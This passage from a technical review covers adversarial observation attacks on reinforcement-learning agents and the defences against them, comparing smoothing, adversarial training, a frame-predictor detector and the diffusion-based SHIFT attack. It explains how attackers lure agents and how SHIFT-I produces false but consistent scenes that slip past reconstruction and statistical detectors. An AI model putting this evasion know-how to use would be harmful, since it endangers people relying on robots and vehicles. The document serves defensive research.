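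The bound holds for any attacker goal, so policy smoothing, which trains a policy to respond similarly to similar inputs, should help against all of them. But the bound is too loose to be a guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $K$ at every step, it allows a gain of up to $141\sqrt{K}\,\bar{R}$. If rewards run from 0 to $\bar{R}$, the bound is informative only when $K$ is below 0.00005. For a normally distributed steering command, a $K$ that small means the attacker can shift the average command by no more than a hundredth of its standard deviation.

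The emphasis on early steps also depends on the attacker's reward being discounted. An attacker who wants a car at a junction by step $H$ gains nothing extra by getting it there sooner. The same kind of argument shows that false observations can raise the probability of any event within $H$ steps by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t<H}K_t}$$

and here every step before the deadline counts equally. If $K_t$ is 0.0001 throughout a lure of 250 steps, the attacker gains at most 11 percentage points.

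### Smoothing the early steps more

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on the state-adversarial process already included a training method that smooths the policy equally at every step. For agents trained with the algorithm PPO, it is called SA-PPO. Yamabe and colleagues weight each step by $\gamma^t$ instead, which they call time-discounted robust training, or TDRT. It minimises

$$-J(\pi) + \lambda \max_\nu \sum_t \gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot|s_t)\big)$$

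Finding the worst perturbation at every step would take too long, so a neural network verifier computes an upper bound on the divergence instead.

They do not give the value of $\gamma$ in this formula. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the smoothing over a 300-step trip would be distributed like this:

| Steps | Uniform smoothing | Time-discounted smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 33% | 67% |
| 101–200 | 33% | 24% |
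| 201–300 | 33% | 9% |

At step 250 the weight has fallen to 0.08, so a policy may react strongly to inputs it meets mainly at that stage. The low weight leaves the policy free to do its own task well, but it could also help an attacker who waits. The policy doesn't receive the time as an input, so training can make it respond differently at early and late steps only if the states differ.

The weights also add up to 95 instead of 300, so with the same $\lambda$, time-discounted smoothing is only about a third as strong overall. This alone should make the agent perform better when nobody attacks it.

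### How smoothing compares with adversarial training

Yamabe and colleagues tested seven kinds of training on the ten Meta-World tasks they had used for their attack. The attacker's goal was again the opposite of the agent's task. They tested each agent against six attacks, including SA-RL, PA-AD and their own imitation attack. The table shows averages over the ten tasks. The second column uses the attack that gave the attacker the highest reward in each task, so a lower number means a more robust agent.

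| Training | Attacker's reward, strongest attack | Agent's own reward, no attack | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (PPO) | 3,234 | 4,545 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Adversarial training against SA-RL (ATLA) | 2,860 | 4,543 | 7.7–7.8 |
| Adversarial training against PA-AD (PA-ATLA) | 2,501 | 4,082 | 8.0–8.5 |
| Regret-based training (RAD) | 2,349 | 4,312 | 4.9–5.0 |
| Smoothing in critical states only (WocaR) | 1,687 | 3,467 | 6.0–7.1 |
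| Uniform smoothing (SA-PPO) | 765 | 3,510 | 3.8–4.2 |
| Time-discounted smoothing (TDRT) | 1,500 | 4,244 | 4.5–4.6 |

With uniform smoothing, even the strongest attacks earned the attacker less than the average of 972 that random noise earned against undefended agents. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's reward by only 12 and 23 per cent, and Yamabe and colleagues call it ineffective against this kind of attack.

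They describe time-discounted smoothing as comparable in robustness to uniform smoothing. This holds for eight tasks, where the averages are 759 and 720. In the other two, time-discounted smoothing gave little or no protection. When the attacker made an agent trained to open a drawer close it instead, the attack earned a reward of 4,860, compared with 4,760 against an undefended agent. When the attacker wanted the arm to press a handle, the summary of results gives the best attack's reward as 1,928, but the full results list 4,067 for the SA-RL attack, not far below the 4,726 against an undefended agent.

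The failure on the drawer is puzzling because the fading of the smoothing over time can't explain it. The attacked agent earned nearly as much as a policy trained to close drawers, so it must have closed this one early in the episode, when the smoothing was strongest.

Yamabe and colleagues report that time discounting improved performance on the agent's own task by an average of 28.2 per cent over uniform smoothing. The largest improvement, 96.5 per cent, was on the drawer task in which the agent had no protection. Over the eight tasks with comparable robustness, the average improvement was 19 per cent.

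Comparing different values of $\lambda$ on four tasks helps show whether this is just the effect of weaker smoothing. When the attacker wanted the drawer open, uniform smoothing held the attacker's reward to about 400 only at settings where the agent's own reward was 4,161 or less. Time-discounted smoothing gave the same protection while the agent earned 4,843, so the timing of the smoothing seems to help here. In the two window tasks, its advantage at equal robustness was only 1 to 4 per cent. When the attacker wanted the drawer closed, time-discounted smoothing failed at every setting, while uniform smoothing either failed too or roughly halved the agent's reward.

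The method also worked on images, though less completely. In the MiniGrid maze, where the attacker wanted a mediocre agent to reach its goal sooner, time-discounted smoothing reduced the score under PA-AD from 0.92 to 0.58 on the small grid and from 0.94 to 0.63 on the large one. The agents scored about 0.4 without an attack. All these results measure reward, so they show how much smoothing hinders an attacker but not how often it prevents the attacker's task from succeeding.

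### Training against an attacker with a goal

*RAT* reports a more favourable result for adversarial training. Its first method, RAT-ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training the paper's preference-based attacker. The second, RAT-WocaR, estimates how much reward the attacker's intended behaviour could earn and trains the agent to keep this low, without training an attacker. The table shows the agents' own rewards under three attacks, averaged over two door tasks and two faucet tasks, so higher is better here.

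| Training | Under the *RAT* attack | Under PA-AD | Under SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-ATLA | 710 | 762 | 550 |
| RAT-WocaR | 973 | 1,104 | 1,493 |
| PA-ATLA | 497 | 456 | 498 |
| ATLA | 709 | 554 | 472 |

RAT-WocaR did best under all three attacks. The case for RAT-ATLA is weaker, because it did no better on average than ordinary ATLA under the attack it had trained against. It did better than ATLA on both door tasks and worse on both faucet tasks.

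None of these agents did well in absolute terms. Trained agents typically received a reward of about 4,500 per episode in Yamabe and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, so even 1,493 suggests that the agents mostly failed at their tasks. The results also don't show how well the defences stop a lure, because *RAT* judges them by the agents' reward and doesn't report how often the attacker's goal succeeded.

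The two papers' conclusions don't directly conflict, because their agents trained against different attackers. Yamabe and colleagues trained agents against attackers who minimised the agents' return, then tested them against attackers with another goal. The agents in *RAT* trained against an attacker with a goal of its own. Such training might help a defender who could guess what attackers want, but that may be hard to guess when, for example, there are many wrong places an attacker could send a delivery robot. Researchers could check whether the protection extends to other goals by training an agent against an attacker who wants a faucet closed and testing it against one who wants a door locked. Neither paper did this.

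The success of RAT-WocaR may even support Yamabe and colleagues. Ordinary WocaR also smooths the policy in states where a wrong action would do serious harm, and in their tests it was more robust than both forms of adversarial training. If RAT-WocaR keeps that smoothing, the smoothing may explain its lead over RAT-ATLA. A comparison with ordinary WocaR would have tested this, but the table in *RAT* does not include one.

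Lee and colleagues defended simulated robots against attacks on their commands by having them practice against a targeted attacker, a method called adversarial training. They combined this with transfer learning, in which a network trained in one setting is the starting point for training in another. The combination halved the rate of successful attacks, and they concluded that the agent needed both methods. A plausible reason is that an untrained robot under constant attack rarely reaches its own goal and so has little to learn from.

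Half the original rate could still be high. Lee and colleagues' most vulnerable robots reached about ten of the attacker's goals per episode before this training, so at half that rate they would still reach about five. The researchers also expect an attacker trained on one version of a robot to do badly against a substantially retrained one. A fair test of any such defence must therefore train a new attacker on the retrained robot, because the robot may otherwise appear robust only because the attack is outdated.

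### Exposing an attack with a frame predictor

The kind of video model that plans an enchanting attack can also help to detect one. Three of the researchers behind the enchanting attack showed this in the same year. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, gave the agent its own copy of the network that Oh and colleagues had designed. At each step, the detector works as follows:

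1. Predict the current frame $\hat{x}_t$ from the previous frames and the actions the agent actually took.
2. Feed both the predicted frame and the observed frame $x_t$ to the agent's policy.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, raise an alarm and act on the predicted frame instead.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian. On the predicted frame, its policy brakes with probability 0.9, continues with probability 0.05 and swerves with probability 0.05. On the observed frame, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The absolute differences add up to 1.6 out of a possible 2, which strongly suggests an attack. With two clean frames, the sum might be 0.1.

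Comparing actions works better than comparing frames pixel by pixel would, because it ignores harmless prediction errors and detects changes in the agent's action, which the attacker has to cause. The perturbations in the experiments changed each pixel by at most 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps, so ordinary prediction errors would hide them in a pixel comparison.

The detector also keeps working during a long attack. A tiny perturbation fools the policy but hardly affects the video model, which can still get the position of everything from the attacked frames. In the experiments, the difference in action probabilities stayed high through attacks lasting 200 frames in a row.

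Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games with three gradient attacks, each applied to half of the time steps. They counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action, since failed attempts would have distorted the detector's accuracy. The detector compared favourably with three others that use one image at a time. Agents that acted on predicted frames kept much of their score when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps, but taking random actions after an alarm did not work.

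In Pong, less accurate video models made worse detectors. The method therefore suits games and controlled indoor settings better than streets, where the next frame is harder to predict.

The tests did not include the enchanting attack or any other lure, but the detector should make luring harder. Unless attackers evade it, they can force only actions that the policy already rates nearly as high as its own choice, because forcing any other action would change the probabilities too much. In the corridor example, this would keep the agent out of the trap if it strongly preferred moving left in cell 3.

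The attackers in these experiments did not know about the detector. Lin and colleagues say that an attacker who did know could start perturbing frames earlier to mislead the video model as well, but would then have to attack more steps and be easier to detect. They knew of no way to make a video model predict a frame that fools the policy.

### False scenes that fit the agent's history

By 2025, attackers had a better option: showing the agent a believable scene that isn't there. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that existing defences look strong mainly because small perturbations barely change what an image depicts. Under an ordinary gradient attack, a pedestrian still looks like a pedestrian, and a defence can clean up the noise.

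The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. The model is trained on clean recordings to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, SHIFT steers the generation to keep the false frame $\tilde{s}_t$ similar to real ones and to lower $Q^\pi(s_t, \pi(\tilde{s}_t))$, the value of taking, in the true state $s_t$, the action the victim would choose on seeing $\tilde{s}_t$.

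SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. It might remove a pedestrian from a crossing and leave the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the victim has seen, so the frames show an imaginary trip, in which the victim might have passed the crossing when in reality it has not.

The table shows the average return over ten runs when the attack is active at every step, with SHIFT-O first and SHIFT-I second. The last two defences use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame.

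| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Driving in AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| None | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| Smoothing (SA-DQN) | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| Partial smoothing (WocaR-DQN) | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| Robust value learning (CAR-DQN) | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Reconstruction (DP-DQN) | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
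| Reconstruction (DMBP) | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Most of the defences achieved almost nothing in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. They preserved more in Freeway, and Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT cuts returns by more than half does not hold for every defence. SHIFT still lowers scores much more than older attacks do. In Freeway, the strongest perturbation limited to 15 brightness levels left DP-DQN with a score of 28.5, while SHIFT-I left it with 10.6 and changed its action at 51 per cent of the steps.

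Policy smoothing can't solve this problem, because a policy smooth enough to produce the same response to a pedestrian and an empty crossing would be useless for driving.

SHIFT-I should also be hard for a frame predictor to catch. Lin and colleagues' detector relies on attacked frames still showing the true scene. If the frames show an imaginary trip, the predictor will continue that trip, and its prediction will match the next false frame. The detector might still catch the start of the attack, because the first false frames have to depart from a real history. SHIFT's tests did not include this detector, but DMBP, which also reconstructs frames from the agent's history, did badly against SHIFT-I.

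Two statistical detectors that look for unusual jumps between successive frames also missed both versions of SHIFT in Freeway, though they caught every attack that used the full 15 brightness levels. A third detector, which recognises images made by diffusion models, flagged 95 to 98 per cent of ordinary generated frames but only 3 to 5 per cent of SHIFT's. It had not been trained on SHIFT's frames, and a detector trained on them might do better.

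Sun and colleagues found no attack that changes the meaning of a scene, fits what the agent saw before and also stays close to the true scene, a weakness that defenders could use. SHIFT-I doesn't stay close to the true scene, so a single trustworthy observation would expose it. A second sensor outside the attacker's control could provide one. SHIFT-O stays closer to the true scene, but its changes can conflict with what the agent saw before, as when a pedestrian suddenly vanishes.

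The attacker also needs a lot of information, including the victim's policy and value estimates, the true state at every step and details of the defences. Generating each false frame takes about 0.2 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card. An Atari agent makes three decisions in that time, although the paper describes the attack as feasible in real time.

SHIFT only tries to lower the return. An attacker could try to lure an agent by replacing the victim's value estimate with one for the attacker's goal. The attacker would then have to find a believable scene for every action on the route, which is harder than finding one that makes the agent take a bad action.

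### The price of robustness

Across the ten robot arm tasks, uniform smoothing reduced the agents' reward without an attack by 23 per cent and time-discounted smoothing by 7 per cent. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests on three simulated running robots, the losses were smaller:

| Robot | Uniform smoothing | Time-discounted smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −10% | −2% |
| HalfCheetah | −19% | −3% |
| Hopper | −3% | −2% |

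In the simpler MiniGrid maze, neither method cost anything noticeable.

In the lane example, the loss comes from correcting real deviations more slowly. The attacker can move the car 0.19 metres off centre within five steps, but only 0.08 metres if the policy corrects a tenth of the measured distance at each step instead of half. However, if a gust of wind pushes the car a metre to the side, it is still 0.59 metres off centre after five steps under the less sensitive policy, compared with 0.03 metres under the original. Given enough time, the attacker can bring the car to the same limit of 0.2 metres under either policy, so smoothing only delays the attack here.

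Reconstructing observations, as DMBP does, reduces reward less. In a simulated highway task in Sun and colleagues' paper, adding DMBP changed the return without an attack from 23.3 to 22.5, well within the variation between runs. It raised the return under an ordinary attack from 2.7 to 16.8, but under the SHIFT-I attack only from 0.8 to 2.5. DMBP also requires extra computation before every action, while a smoothed policy runs as fast as an ordinary one.

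Smoothing and reconstruction work at different stages, so a developer could use both. Yamabe and colleagues consider them complementary but did not test them together.
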